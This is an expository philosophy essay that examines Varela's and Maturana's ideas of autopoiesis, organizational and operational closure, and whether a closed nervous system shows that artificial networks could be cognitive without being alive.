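# Operational closure without life: does the nervous system set a precedent for cognition in artificial networks?

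## What do autopoiesis, autonomy and operational closure mean?

The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) held that a system can be autonomous without being alive. He called any closed network of interdependent processes autonomous, and one of his main examples was the nervous system. If the nervous system is cognitive because of this closure, an artificial network with the same kind of closure might be cognitive too. But the nervous system sets no precedent for machines if it is cognitive only as part of a living body.

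Most of the vocabulary comes from Varela's work in the early 1970s with his former teacher, the neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, and from *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), which Varela wrote alone. Some of the terms have everyday meanings that mislead. Varela's "autonomy", for instance, concerns how a system comes to be a distinct thing, whereas in robotics an autonomous machine is one that copes robustly and flexibly with its surroundings.

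### Autopoiesis

In the 1960s Maturana was teaching biology to medical students in Santiago, and they kept asking him what all living things have in common. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he had no way of knowing when the list was complete, as he recalls in his introduction to Maturana and Varela (1980), *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. He and Varela eventually answered that living systems produce themselves. Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis" for this, from the Greek for "self" and "production".

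The standard example is a single cell. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009), a paper on what artificial intelligence still lacks as a model of natural cognition, describes how the cell's metabolism and membrane depend on each other. The metabolism, a network of chemical reactions, produces the molecules that keep the reactions going and those that form the membrane. Without the membrane, the molecules would diffuse into the surrounding fluid and the reactions would stop.

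Maturana and Varela generalize from this to define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, the components continuously regenerate the network that produced them, and they make it a concrete unit in space by fixing its boundary. A car is not autopoietic, because its parts are made in a factory by processes that have nothing to do with how the car runs. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that their operation produces something other than themselves. A crystal is not autopoietic either, because its organization consists in the relative positions of its parts, whereas a cell continually replaces its parts and keeps only the relations of production among them constant.

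Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis is necessary and sufficient for a physical system to be alive. They regarded living systems as a particular kind of machine and dismissed the view that people could never design them. But on their account any autopoietic artifact would be alive, so describing autonomy without life requires a wider concept.

### Why Varela separated autonomy from autopoiesis

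In his joint work with Maturana, Varela treated autonomy as a property of autopoietic systems, which subordinate every change they undergo to maintaining their own organization. By the late 1970s he had become unhappy with this account. Other writers had begun to apply autopoiesis loosely, even to social institutions, and he complained in his 1979 book that they "confuse autopoiesis with autonomy" (quoted in Froese and Ziemke).

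*Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (Whitaker, 2003), a lexicon of Maturana and Varela's terms, reproduces passages in which Varela gives his reasons. Autopoiesis requires the production of components and a topological boundary, such as a membrane, that divides an inside from an outside. Varela found both conditions unsatisfactory for animal societies and human institutions. A parliament, for example, does not produce its members and has no membrane around it. Varela still thought that such systems assert an identity through their own functioning, and he wanted a term for this that did not treat them as cells.

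Maturana and Varela planned an appendix on social and ethical implications for their essay on autopoiesis, but it never appeared because they could not agree on what it should contain. Maturana later defined a social system as a collection of living systems that serve as the medium for one another's autopoiesis. Varela's objection did not end the looser usage. Whitaker's best-known example is the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who based a theory of social systems on autopoiesis but, in Whitaker's view, never explained which elements of society satisfy the original definition.

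Varela's remedy was the concept of organizational closure. His 1979 definition has two clauses:

1. The processes form a network in which they depend on one another, recursively, both for being generated and for being realized.
2. Together the processes constitute a unity that one can recognize in the domain where they take place.

Unlike the definition of autopoiesis, this definition doesn't require the system to produce its components, and it requires a recognizable unity instead of a physical boundary. The processes can occur in any domain. Froese and Ziemke list multicellular organisms, the immune system, the nervous system and social systems among the things Varela meant it to cover. Autopoiesis is then the special case in which the processes are biochemical and the system makes its own material parts.

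Along with the new concept, Varela introduced what he called the closure thesis, which states that every autonomous system is organizationally closed. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) dates its first publication to 1978, the year before the book. In a paper with Joseph Goguen from the same year, Varela made the broader claim that every "system-whole" is organizationally closed.

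Varela introduces the 1979 version of the thesis with the words "We shall say that", so it reads as a proposal for making an intuitive notion exact, and it is hard to see what observation could count against it. In practice, he and his followers use the thesis in both directions, so they also treat a system as autonomous because it is closed. One can still dispute whether the two clauses capture what makes living things autonomous or are too broad.

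Varela's wording on this point changed. In a 1981 restatement, which Whitaker prints beside the earlier one, the components of an autonomous system regenerate the network of interactions "that produced them" and specify the system's boundaries, which is much closer to autopoiesis. Whitaker nonetheless reads Varela as holding throughout that an autonomous system need not produce its own components, and Varela's examples support this reading. The difference matters considerably for artificial networks, because a program running on a computer might satisfy a condition about processes that depend on one another, but it does not make the chips it runs on.

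### Feedback, self-organization and two kinds of closure

Rubin and colleagues, who tie organizational closure to living beings in their own proposal, complain that writers regularly confuse it with feedback and self-organization. The confusion is understandable because all three involve circular causation.

Feedback is the simplest. A heater warms a room until a thermostat switches it off, and when the room cools, the thermostat switches it on again. Each device affects what the other does, but neither made the other, and both remain intact if someone cuts the wire between them. Maturana and Varela also argue that when a machine's output affects its input through the environment, one is describing a larger machine that includes the environment and the loop, so the loop should not be counted as internal to the original device.

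In self-organization, local interactions produce an overall pattern, which then constrains the interactions that sustain it. When oil heats evenly in a pan, rising and sinking currents can settle into regular cells, which then guide the oil's movement. In an appendix on how the concepts relate, Froese and Ziemke treat this two-way determination between parts and whole as common to all the systems that interest them. They say organizational closure requires not only reciprocal causation, in which processes influence one another, but also reciprocal generation, in which processes bring one another about.

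It is not always easy to distinguish causing a process from generating it. One could say that the rising current in the pan generates the sinking one, since neither would exist without the other. Much depends on what counts as a process, and Froese and Ziemke concede that nobody has settled this outside chemistry. In a cell, the membrane at least gives some indication of where the system ends. Varela designed the concept of autonomy to apply beyond cells, but Froese and Ziemke see as yet no accepted method for telling whether an abstract domain, such as the changing states of a simulated network, contains an autonomous system.

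The remaining distinction is between operational and organizational closure. Many authors treat the two terms as synonyms. Froese and Ziemke note this in a footnote and suggest using the terms differently. They would apply "operational closure" to any system that an observer has chosen to describe as self-contained rather than as a device that turns inputs into outputs. In such a description, every operation results from earlier operations of the same system and leads to further ones, while the environment only alters the conditions under which this happens. On their proposal, a system is organizationally closed if, once an observer has described it appropriately in this way, it also turns out to involve some form of self-production.

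It is easy to describe a system as operationally closed in this sense. In a passage Whitaker quotes, Goguen and Varela say that influences from the environment become perturbations if one stresses the system's autonomy, and inputs if one stresses the environment. With some ingenuity, one could describe the heater, the thermostat and the room together as a closed system whose states follow from one another, with the weather as an outside disturbance, but this would not imply that the system produces itself.

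In their appendix, Froese and Ziemke distinguish three nested classes of system. Self-organizing systems are the widest class, autonomous (that is, organizationally closed) systems fall within it, and autopoietic systems fall within the autonomous ones. A living cell belongs to all three. If Varela was right about the immune system, it belongs only to the first two. Froese and Ziemke call the autonomy that comes with organizational closure "constitutive autonomy". They also require it to be precarious, a condition that neither of the 1979 clauses mentions, meaning that the system must sustain its identity under conditions that tend to break it up.

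Varela himself did not observe the distinction between the two closures. Varela (1997) uses "operational closure" for a circular process whose primary effect is its own production, and cites the 1979 book, where the corresponding term is "organizational closure". *The Creative Circle* likewise attributes the formation of multicellular organisms to operational closure and adds that the unity vanishes when the circular linkage breaks. This inconsistency matters beyond specialists because someone could show that a network is operationally closed in the weak sense, which may require only a change of description, and then draw a conclusion that only self-production could support.

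### Closed systems and their surroundings

A closed system still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. A cell takes in nutrients and gets rid of waste, and it dies if this exchange stops. Maturana and Varela's diagram of the cellular network shows this exchange as arrows crossing the boundary, labelled in the caption as the system's "necessary material openness". Closure refers to the way the system's processes depend on one another. The psychologist Jean Piaget made the same point in the 1960s when he objected to treating organisms simply as open systems and wrote that closure and exchange are on different levels.

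The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had earlier described systems with this combination as "open to energy but closed to information and control". Rubin and colleagues count Ashby among the sources of Varela's concept. However, Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, grant that the early work on autopoiesis referred to Ashby a few times but consider the two frameworks radically incompatible in their theoretical foundations. Ashby's phrase is still useful for identifying the part that is hard to grasp, which is how anything could be closed to information.

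Maturana and Varela meant that an event outside a system can set off a change in it, but the system's own makeup determines which change occurs. Such an event is a perturbation, whereas an instruction would specify the result. For example, when a stiff new leather shoe rubs against a heel, the skin thickens into a callus over some weeks. The same rubbing would wear away a block of soft wood, because wood is made differently from skin.

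The shoes also change, stretching and creasing where the foot presses on them, until foot and shoe fit each other. This is an example of structural coupling, a history of interactions in which a system and its environment trigger changes in each other without either determining what those changes will be. Maturana distinguishes a system's organization, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the actual parts and relations that realize it at a given time. During coupling, the system's structure changes while its organization stays the same. If the organization is lost, the system disintegrates and the coupling ends. Maturana adds that structural coupling occurs in anything whose structure can change through repeated interactions without loss of organization, including nonliving things such as the shoe.

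An observer can still call the rubbing an input and the callus an output. Maturana and Varela accept that an observer can treat even an autopoietic system this way, as a component in some larger arrangement, but they hold that this description does not reveal the system's own organization.

However, the contrast between perturbation and instruction is not enough to set autopoietic systems apart. Every physical thing responds according to its makeup, including the block of wood and a computer when someone presses a key. If closure to information meant only this, everything would have it. Maturana and Varela add the condition that whatever changes an autopoietic system undergoes are always subordinate to maintaining its organization. The skin, for example, thickens as part of a body that keeps replacing its tissues, while the wood only wears down.

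### Enactivism

Enactivism made these concepts part of cognitive science. It began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists hold that cognition is the activity of an autonomous system engaged with its surroundings, rather than the processing of internal representations of a world given in advance. In a letter tentatively dated to 1998 in Observer Web's archive *Francisco J. Varela*, Varela attributed the view's appeal to the failure of computational theories to account for even elementary feats such as walking or perceiving an object in a natural setting. Froese and Ziemke report that later enactive work has placed biological autonomy and lived experience more explicitly at the center. It has also given a large role to sense-making, the idea that events matter to a system because they are good or bad for its own continuation. The definition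 of autonomy therefore matters to enactivists as well as biologists. If the two clauses of the 1979 definition are enough for the autonomy that cognition requires, cognition need not be confined to living things. If autonomy also requires a system to keep itself in existence, far fewer artificial networks are candidates.

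## In what sense is the nervous system closed, and did Varela call it cognitive?

Maturana arrived at the idea of a closed nervous system in the 1960s through experiments on vision, before he and Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis.

### Maturana's work on color vision

In the late 1950s Maturana studied the frog's eye with Jerome Lettvin, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They described certain retinal cells as feature detectors and took for granted that a frog perceives an independent world and uses the information to compute suitable behavior. Maturana kept this assumption in 1961, when he and Samy Frenk began to study how pigeons see form. It caused no difficulty until 1964, when he and Frenk began studying color with Gabriela Uribe.

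The group examined ganglion cells, whose fibers carry activity from the retina to the brain. Other researchers had already described some that respond in opposite ways to different parts of the spectrum, for example by firing more under red light and less under green. Maturana recalls in his introduction to Maturana and Varela that the group had trouble matching the cells' activity to the colors of things. Many arrangements of light that differ in wavelength and geometry look the same color to a person. The same light can also look like different colors. If a red lamp and a white lamp light a wall and someone's hand blocks the red one, the hand's shadow receives only white light but looks bluish green.

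Maturana and his colleagues therefore stopped trying to correlate activity in the retina with the physical stimulus and tried to correlate it with the color that the subject experiences. To do this, they had to describe the activity of the ganglion cells without referring to the stimulus, and treat the subject's report of a color as if it represented the state of the whole nervous system. Maturana says this let them generate the observer's entire color space, a result they published in 1968 in what he calls "a very unknown article". He concluded that light only triggers activity in the nervous system, and that the nervous system determines what that activity is.

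The color work is good evidence against the simple theory that each experienced color corresponds to a wavelength, but it is weaker evidence for closure. Someone who thinks the brain processes inputs can also explain the colored shadow by saying that the brain estimates the overall tint of the lighting and corrects for it, which makes white light in a reddish scene look greenish. On this account the light is still an input, although the result depends on the whole scene. Maturana's own description suggests that closure was a premise of the new method rather than something he measured. The method's success shows that describing the nervous system as closed can be useful, but other descriptions remain possible.

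### The closed network, step by step

Maturana's fullest statement of the idea as sole author is in *Biology of Language* (Maturana, 1978). He defines the nervous system as a network of neurons in which any change in the relative activity of some neurons leads to a change in the relative activity of others, or of the same ones. A neuron responds the same way to a given pattern of activity whether that pattern began with light on the retina or with other neurons.

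Maturana argues that the nervous system is a closed network even though activity seems to begin with sensory neurons and end with motor neurons. Motor activity moves the body, and that movement changes what the sense organs register. When a person turns their head, for instance, the image on each retina shifts. Motor neurons therefore act on sensory neurons through the environment.

Maturana compares this gap with the synaptic cleft, the narrow space between one neuron and the next. An observer who could stand in the cleft would see one surface that delivers an output and another that receives an input, and would describe the nervous system as an open system with two ends. This would be a mistake, because the observer would have opened the network by standing in it. Maturana thinks we make the same mistake when we stand in the environment, between an animal's muscles and its sense organs,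 and speak of stimuli entering and behavior coming out.

It follows that "input" and "output" are an observer's labels. Maturana and Varela infer that the nervous system, as a network, has no inside or outside, and that nothing in its organization distinguishes internally caused changes in its activity from externally caused ones. Maturana therefore holds that the nervous system operates the same way in perception and hallucination, and that people distinguish the two by comparing an organism's behavior with its surroundings.

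Maturana illustrates this with a pilot who lands in thick fog. The pilot sees only the instruments and keeps their readings within a certain sequence. When friends on the ground praise the landing, the pilot is puzzled, because he only manipulated some relations inside the plane. Maturana adds that these internal operations amount to a flight only if the structure of the plane matches the medium around it. In an animal, he attributes the match to structural coupling during evolution and during the individual's life.

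The argument has at least two difficulties. One is that Maturana and Varela, in their own account of feedback, assign any loop through the environment to a larger machine. By that rule, the loop through the world should belong to the animal and its surroundings together, not to the nervous system. They answer that the interactions among neurons define the nervous system, whatever lies between the neurons, but this makes its closure partly a matter of definition.

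The other difficulty is that the world differs from a synaptic cleft. The neurons on either side of a cleft produce most of what crosses it, whereas a clap of thunder reaches the ear no matter what the animal was doing. Maturana allows for this by calling the thunder a perturbation, so his claim is compatible with outside causes. He claims only that neuronal activity always leads to more neuronal activity. This is close to the weak sense of operational closure, in which a system counts as closed because someone has described it in a certain way.

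Maturana also limits closure to the activity of neurons, but the cells themselves are open to the rest of the body. Learning changes how neurons are built, and he argues that the network's operation could not cause this change by itself. Neurons can change because they are also living cells, affected by the chemical products of other cells and dependent on the organism for the physical and chemical conditions in which they live.

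### Two loops

Maturana's argument combines a loop that runs from neuron to neuron inside the body with one that passes through the muscles, the world and the sense organs. Varela describes the two loops separately in *The Creative Circle*.

He calls the loop through muscles and senses a "sensorimotor synapse", because a set of muscles acts on the sense organs much as one neuron acts on the next. In his example, the knee jerk, a tap stretches a tendon and receptors respond to the pull. Motor neurons in the spinal cord then change their activity, making the muscles contract and counteract the stretch. Such loops can close within the body, but they often pass through the world, as when someone reaches for a cup while watching their hand.

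The internal loop begins once activity has passed the sense organs. Varela points out that for each fiber bringing activity from the retina into the visual cortex, about 100 others arrive at the same place from all over the brain. He compares the retina's contribution to one new voice on the floor of a stock market. Some chemicals also travel along a nerve fiber against the direction of the electrical impulses and affect the preceding neuron. On this view, the retina modulates ongoing activity.

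The internal loop can continue with little help from the sensorimotor loop. During a vivid dream, for example, the brain is highly active while most of the body's muscles are nearly paralyzed. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein shows what the sensorimotor loop contributes. Kittens grew up in darkness except for sessions in the light, in which one kitten walked and carried another. The carried kitten did not learn to guide its behavior by sight. Maturana describes the experiment in his essay "Biology of Cognition", which he and Varela reprint.

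Maturana takes the result as evidence that seeing consists in correlating muscular activity with sensory activity, and not in handling an environment. The experiment does support a role for self-produced movement in learning to see. But the passive kitten had plenty of connections among its neurons and received light on its retinas. It lacked the normal relation between its own steps and the changes in what it saw, which depends on the world as well as on the brain. So if the experiment supports closure, it supports the closure of the loop that includes the environment.

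Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, combines the two loops in one definition. The nervous system consists of subnetworks that act on one another and together produce coherent patterns of activity. These patterns keep certain correlations between the sensory and motor surfaces constant and give rise to the behavior of the whole organism as a unit moving in space. Varela stresses that the closure is "operational (not interactional!)". He means closure in the mathematical sense of recursion, in which the results of an operation become the material for its next application. He says it would be nonsense to think of the nervous system as isolated.

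In the same paper's definition of autopoiesis, the components of a cell regenerate the network that produces them. Varela's definition of neural closure has no such clause, and the patterns of activity it describes do not make the neurons or keep them alive. Yet earlier in the paper he says that the primary effect of any closure is its own production. The two statements are consistent if what the nervous system produces is more activity, but that is a much more limited kind of self-production than a cell's.

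Varela sometimes gives the internal loop more weight than the other. He thinks it is so inventive that almost any material can serve as its environment, and he cites the virtual reality of the 1990s as an example. The images were crude and the program ran on a personal computer, but after about 15 minutes people felt that they inhabited a body in the new world and could fly through walls. He also says, however, that a system with no possibility of coupled activity would be "a mere solipsistic ghost", so he does not treat the internal loop as sufficient for a mind.

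### Cognition as a property of living systems

None of this yet makes the nervous system cognitive. In the early writings, Maturana attributes cognition to living systems as such. "Biology of Cognition", which he wrote before the joint work on autopoiesis, calls a system cognitive if its organization defines a range of interactions in which it can act to help maintain itself. Living is then a process of cognition, and Maturana states that this holds for organisms with and without a nervous system.

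He gives the nervous system a more modest role. An organism without one interacts with physical and chemical events, such as the absorption of a molecule or a photon. An animal with one can also interact with relations among such events. When a cat sees a bird, light changes individual receptors in the cat's eyes, but the cat's behavior depends on the relations among the active receptors. The nervous system therefore expands the range of things the organism can interact with, but "it does not create cognition".

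Maturana also derives the closed organization of the nervous system from the circular organization of the living system. An animal must keep certain relations between its sensory and motor surfaces constant to survive as it moves around, and the nervous system has the architecture to do this. A defender of the closure reading would need the reverse order of explanation, in which the nervous system is cognitive because its activity is closed, and life merely keeps it running.

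Maturana and Varela take the same view in their joint essay, published in Chile in the early 1970s. They define the cognitive domain of an autopoietic system as all the interactions it can enter without losing its identity, and they write that autopoiesis generates cognition. In their appendix on the nervous system, they describe a closed network that nonetheless takes part in the organism's autopoiesis. If the network fails to generate the relations the organism needs, the organism disintegrates. In 1978 Maturana repeats that a nervous system enlarges the range of states open to a living system without changing the nature of its operation.

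Read literally, however, one sentence in the joint essay leaves room for closed systems that are cognitive without being alive. In a passage on prediction, Maturana and Varela refer to "the possible cognitive phenomenology generated by any closed system", and then mention living systems as proof that such a thing exists. They do not develop the idea, and everything around it concerns autopoietic systems, so it would be rash to rely much on it.

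All these passages support the organism reading, in which the nervous system is cognitive only as part of a living body. Since Varela signed the joint essay, they represent his view in the early 1970s as well as Maturana's.

### What Varela wrote later

Varela had more reason than Maturana to look for cognition in parts of an organism, because he had separated autonomy from autopoiesis. Once the nervous system counts as autonomous in its own right, one can ask whether it also has its own cognitive domain.

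Varela makes the separation in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). According to Civilization Emerging's summary of the book, he applies his general account of autonomous systems to the immune and nervous systems "and their cognitive processes". This description groups the nervous system with another closed network inside the body and attributes cognitive processes to both. In *The Creative Circle*, a few years later, Varela calls the nervous system "a part of our unity as biological beings". He traces human cognition to two circles that the nervous system superimposes: one in the living body and one in our ability to describe our own descriptions.

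Enactivists still use the 1979 book, *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. A new edition by Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson appeared in 2025. According to Penguin Random House, it adds introductory essays and more than 220 marginal annotations.

The immune system became a large part of Varela's research. Vaz (2011), a colleague from that time, recounts that Varela took part in the work of Antonio Coutinho's immunology unit at the Pasteur Institute in Paris from 1986 to 1996, from seminars to the design of experiments. He published about twenty papers and chapters on immunology in those years, including a 1988 chapter with Coutinho, Bruno Dupire and Nelson Vaz titled "Cognitive Networks: Immune, Neural, and Otherwise".

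In a discussion of this work, Świątczak explains that Varela saw the nervous and immune systems as alike because both are distributed networks whose elements do not function as the symbols of a computation. Varela took the immune system as evidence that there are several kinds of cognitive system and that a system can be cognitive without a nervous system. The word "Otherwise" in the title suggests that he allowed for further kinds.

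In *The Emergent Self*, Varela (1996) defends immune closure partly by arguing that the immune system does more than fight invaders, which was how textbooks of the time described its role. If defense were its only function, it should shrink to nothing in an animal that meets no invaders, yet he reports that mice raised without outside challenges have normal immune systems. He concludes that the system has a network organization of its own and that its activity constitutes the identity of the body. Mice raised without germs actually have underdeveloped immune tissue, especially in the gut, but their immune systems do work, which fits the idea that much of the activity comes from within. This evidence does not show that the activity is cognitive.

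The 1988 chapter is the best support in Varela's work for the closure reading. If immune and neural networks are both cognitive, a natural explanation is that both have a closed, distributed organization. But both also consist of living cells and help keep the same animal alive, so the comparison doesn't show whether closure would be enough in a network with neither of these features.

Varela's terminology in the 1990s is less uniform than the chapter's title suggests. In *The Emergent Self* he says that he has a cellular identity, an immune identity and a cognitive identity, using "cognitive" only for the brain. He describes an organism as "a mesh of virtual selves", a phrase close to the title of his 1991 essay "Organism: A Meshwork of Selfless Selves". By a virtual self he means a coherent whole that arises from many local interactions but isn't located in any one of them. On this view,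 the nervous system has a self of its own, which is one of several that make up the organism.

Varela's most careful statement is in *Patterns of Life*, which grew out of a 1993 lecture and reuses some ideas from the 1991 essay. He writes that the closure of the nervous system brings about a coherence "which is embedded in the organism", and he calls this coherence a cognitive identity. Both the closure reading and the organism reading have some support here, since closure produces the identity and the identity is embedded in the organism. The next few sentences favor the organism reading, because Varela defines the cognitive self there as how the organism becomes a distinct entity in space through its own activity.

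The rest of the paper also fits the organism reading better. Varela argues that a bacterium is cognitive even though it has no neurons, and he presents the cognition of animals with brains as a continuation of the same basic process. His two opening propositions, on identity and on the interactions that identity makes possible, are both about organisms. He adds that there cannot be "a disembodied theory of life".

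Varela did change his mind: he extended cognition to parts of the organism while still attributing it to the organism as a whole. In the early 1970s, he and Maturana attributed cognition to the living system and held that the nervous system widens its cognitive range. By 1988 he was also willing to call networks within the organism cognitive. In 1997 he still wrote of a cognitive identity generated by neural closure, but he also treated the single cell as cognitive and described the neural self as a way for the organism to be a unit. Every system he calls cognitive in these writings is either an organism or part of one.

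### How far enactivism departs from Maturana

The other change in Varela's thinking concerns meaning, and it separates enactivism from the theory Maturana continued to defend. *Patterns of Life* illustrates it with a bacterium swimming toward a higher concentration of sugar. Sugar has chemical effects even when no organism is present, but Varela says it is significant as food only to a bacterium that uses it to continue existing. The bacterium's closed organization creates a perspective from which some things in its surroundings matter and others do not. Varela calls this added significance a "surplus of signification". He similarly claims that animals with nervous systems must value whatever they encounter in some way, by liking, disliking or ignoring it.

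Maturana starts from the same circular organization and draws almost the opposite conclusion. If a closed system cannot distinguish inside from outside, it has no environment toward which it could take an attitude. The environment exists for the observer, who sees both the organism and its surroundings. In 1978 Maturana restricts notions such as meaning and representation to the coordinated behavior of organisms that have developed together, as in language. Even there, he says, observers apply these notions, and the notions do not explain how a living system works. He would agree that the bacterium is cognitive, but only in the sense that it acts effectively in a domain where it can survive.

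Maturana also doesn't regard freedom from outside instruction as special to living things. He rejects the contrast enactivists often draw between an organism, which determines its own behavior, and a machine that someone controls from outside, because even a tape recorder's response to a pressed button depends on its own structure. Enactivists therefore keep his account of how an organism and its surroundings interact, but they treat closure as the source of a self with a point of view, which he never did.

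Some philosophers who side with Maturana on this question argue that closure cannot play that role, because a closed loop has no starting point and isn't directed at anything. An observer can call one part of the loop the environment and say that the rest is directed at it, but nothing in the loop singles out that part. These philosophers add that many lifeless things interact selectively with their surroundings. A candle flame melts wax, which rises through the wick and vaporizes, feeding the flame. The vapor burns with the oxygen in the air and not with the argon, but nobody concludes that oxygen matters to the flame.

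The objection is strong against any view that closure alone gives a system a perspective, and it applies to the nervous system as much as to the bacterium. Enactivists can answer that a bacterium, unlike a flame, changes its behavior when its situation gets worse. That may well be the right answer, but it relies on how the bacterium keeps itself alive, not on its processes forming a loop.

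## What would a closed nervous system show about artificial networks?

One can assemble Varela's claims about the nervous system into an argument about machines:

1. The nervous system is operationally closed: activity in it results from earlier activity and leads to more.
2. The nervous system is cognitive.
3. The nervous system is not autopoietic, because its activity does not manufacture neurons.
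4. So cognition does not require autopoiesis.
5. So a closed artificial network may be cognitive, even though it is not alive.

### Which steps are valid?

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to establish step 4, at least in one sense, because a single cognitive system that is not autopoietic refutes the claim that all cognitive systems are. Premise 1 is irrelevant here, since the step would still hold if the nervous system were an open chain running from the eyes to the muscles.

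However, this shows only that a cognitive system need not itself be autopoietic. It does not show that cognition can occur where nothing is autopoietic, because the only example is part of a living animal. Similarly, a stomach is not an organism, but it helps to nourish one. A flask containing acid and the right enzymes could do some of the stomach's work, such as breaking down food, but it could not provide nourishment without an organism to nourish. If cognition is like breaking down food, a suitable network could do it outside any living thing. If it is like nourishment, a network's activity is cognitive only because of the animal it serves.

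Step 5 is fair if "may" means only that a network's failure to produce its own parts doesn't rule out its being cognitive, but it fails if "may" means that closure is a reason to think the network is cognitive. A hot-air balloon shows that flight doesn't require wings, but the balloon's roundness is no reason to think that round things can fly. The stronger conclusion needs the further premise that the nervous system is cognitive because it is closed.

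Someone who shares Maturana's early view can reject the argument sooner, at premise 2. On that view only the animal is cognitive, so its nervous system is not a counterexample.

### The two readings

On the closure reading, the nervous system is cognitive because of how its activity is organized, while the body supplies fuel, repairs and something to move. One reason to believe this is that machines can do some of the body's work without affecting the mind. A person whose kidneys have failed can go on thinking for years while a dialysis machine cleans their blood. Conversely, someone in a coma may have a healthy heart and liver. Mental life seems to depend on what the neurons are doing, as long as metabolism keeps them working.

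Some of Varela's remarks fit this reading well. He says the key question is how the brain uses its own ongoing dynamics to make otherwise meaningless interactions relevant. *The Embodied Mind*, in a passage Thompson quotes in *The Enactive Approach*, describes operationally closed systems in general as enacting a world.

Defenders of the organism reading can accept the medical facts, because their claim is about what makes neural activity cognition rather than merely complicated activity. An animal can die, so some situations are better for it than others, and its neural activity can succeed or fail at helping it avoid death. In a loop of activity considered on its own, one pattern follows another and none is a mistake. The dialysis patient is still an organism for which things can go well or badly, and the person in a coma has lost the activity through which an organism deals with its surroundings,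 so neither case decides between the readings.

Four cases show more clearly where they part:

| Case | Closure reading | Organism reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system in an animal | Cognitive in its own right | The animal is cognitive, by means of its nervous system |
| Neural tissue kept alive outside a body | Cognitive if its activity still forms a closed network | Not cognitive as a network, because it is no longer part of an organism |
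| Robot with a recurrent controller (a network whose activity feeds back into itself) | A good candidate, since activity circulates within the controller and through the robot's surroundings | Not cognitive, because the robot has no living body to maintain |
| Program run in a loop | Cognitive if circular operation is enough | Not cognitive |

The isolated tissue is the most useful test because its cells are alive but the organism is gone. It is a problem for both sides. Tissue with no senses or muscles has only the internal loop, and Varela denied that a system with no possibility of coupled activity could have more than a ghost of a mind. Anyone who bases cognition on closure and agrees with Varela must therefore require the outer loop as well. Those who agree with Maturana that living is itself a process of cognition must say that each neuron in the dish is cognitive but the network they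 form is not.

The hardest case for the closure reading is a program that adds one to a number, stores the result and starts again. It satisfies the bare definition of operational closure, since each operation results from the last and leads to the next. Varela would not have welcomed this example, because he thought the brain could not be understood as a computer "in any interesting sense". But if the program is not cognitive, anyone who holds the closure reading has to explain what the nervous system's closure has that the program's lacks.

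### Closure in cells and closure in brains

A critic could also object that the argument uses "closure" in two senses. In a cell, closure means that components produce components, while in the nervous system it means that activity produces activity. One neuron's firing affects another's, but it does not build the other neuron.

If metabolism stops for good, the cell falls apart. Deep anesthesia can nearly silence the cortex for a while, but the neurons survive and become active again when the drug wears off. So even if closure makes a cell cognitive and the nervous system is closed, it doesn't follow that the nervous system is cognitive, because a network may not gain from staying active what a cell gains from producing itself.

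Varela's defenders can reply that he deliberately made the 1979 definition general, so firing that causes more firing could count as one process generating another. This removes the ambiguity, but the property that nervous systems and artificial networks share may then be too general to explain why either is cognitive.

Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, distinguish closure from a mere loop. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and flows back, but conditions outside the cycle are enough to keep it going. Organisms are different because they contain structures that channel the flow of energy and matter and that depend on one another for their upkeep. In their view, biological autonomy requires this stricter kind of closure, and also requires a system to act on its environment and regulate itself.

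By this standard, the nervous system has a better claim to closure than the water cycle. Activity strengthens and weakens the connections between neurons, and those connections channel later activity, even if living cells have to make them in the first place. If the wiring were fixed, impulses running through it would resemble the water cycle, because the body, not the impulses, would build and maintain the channels.

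### Neural activity and metabolism

The strongest support for the closure reading comes from Barandiaran and Moreno's *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, which argues that the nervous system is "hierarchically decoupled" from metabolism.

The need for decoupling arises with size. According to Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), self-construction and activity in the environment are two aspects of one organization in simple organisms, because movement relies on the same kinds of material transformation as internal processes. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) explain in *Adaptivity* that this arrangement could not support complex behavior in large animals, because chemical signals spread too slowly through a big body and interfere with metabolic reactions. Neurons carry fast electrical signals along particular routes and keep this signaling largely separate from their own upkeep.

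The relationship is hierarchical because metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy. It is a decoupling because metabolism doesn't determine what the neurons will do. Someone trying to predict the activity of a group of neurons would learn little from the state of the kidneys, or even from the neurons' own metabolism, and much more from what other neurons were doing and how the animal was interacting with its surroundings. Similarly, the pattern of nerve impulses determines how a muscle moves, but the energy for the movement comes from the muscle. Barandiaran and Moreno compare this to two computers connected by a wire, where the sequence of signals matters and their electrical energy does not. Plants lack this separation, since one can't explain how a plant responds to light without considering how fast it grows.

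If they are right, neural activity has an organization that one can study largely on its own terms, as the closure reading requires. The comparison with computers also suggests that some other material might carry the same patterns.

Barandiaran and Moreno add that cognitive success is different from staying alive. They argue that the opposite of cognition is something like coma, madness or incoherent behavior, rather than death or illness. They imagine a dog, Coggy, that barks at its owner one day because he smells different. They attribute the barking to a breakdown in Coggy's habit of recognizing him, not to evolution or metabolic need. The example isn't very convincing, since wariness of a familiar figure with a strange smell could easily have helped the dog's ancestors survive. A hunger strike is a better example, because the striker deliberately acts against the body's needs. Gambarotto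 and Mossio report that the main argument for separating cognitive from biological autonomy is that cognitive abilities don't always help an organism maintain itself and sometimes endanger it.

Barandiaran and Moreno propose that an animal's ways of dealing with the world rest on patterns of neural activity, and that each pattern lasts only while the behavior it produces goes as expected. The patterns also come to support one another, so when one breaks down, others may too. On this account, cognition appears when neural activity mainly serves to preserve the whole web of patterns. Barandiaran and Moreno do not conclude that any closed network would be cognitive. They present their account as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody had studied the brain's overall dynamics at the scale needed to test it.

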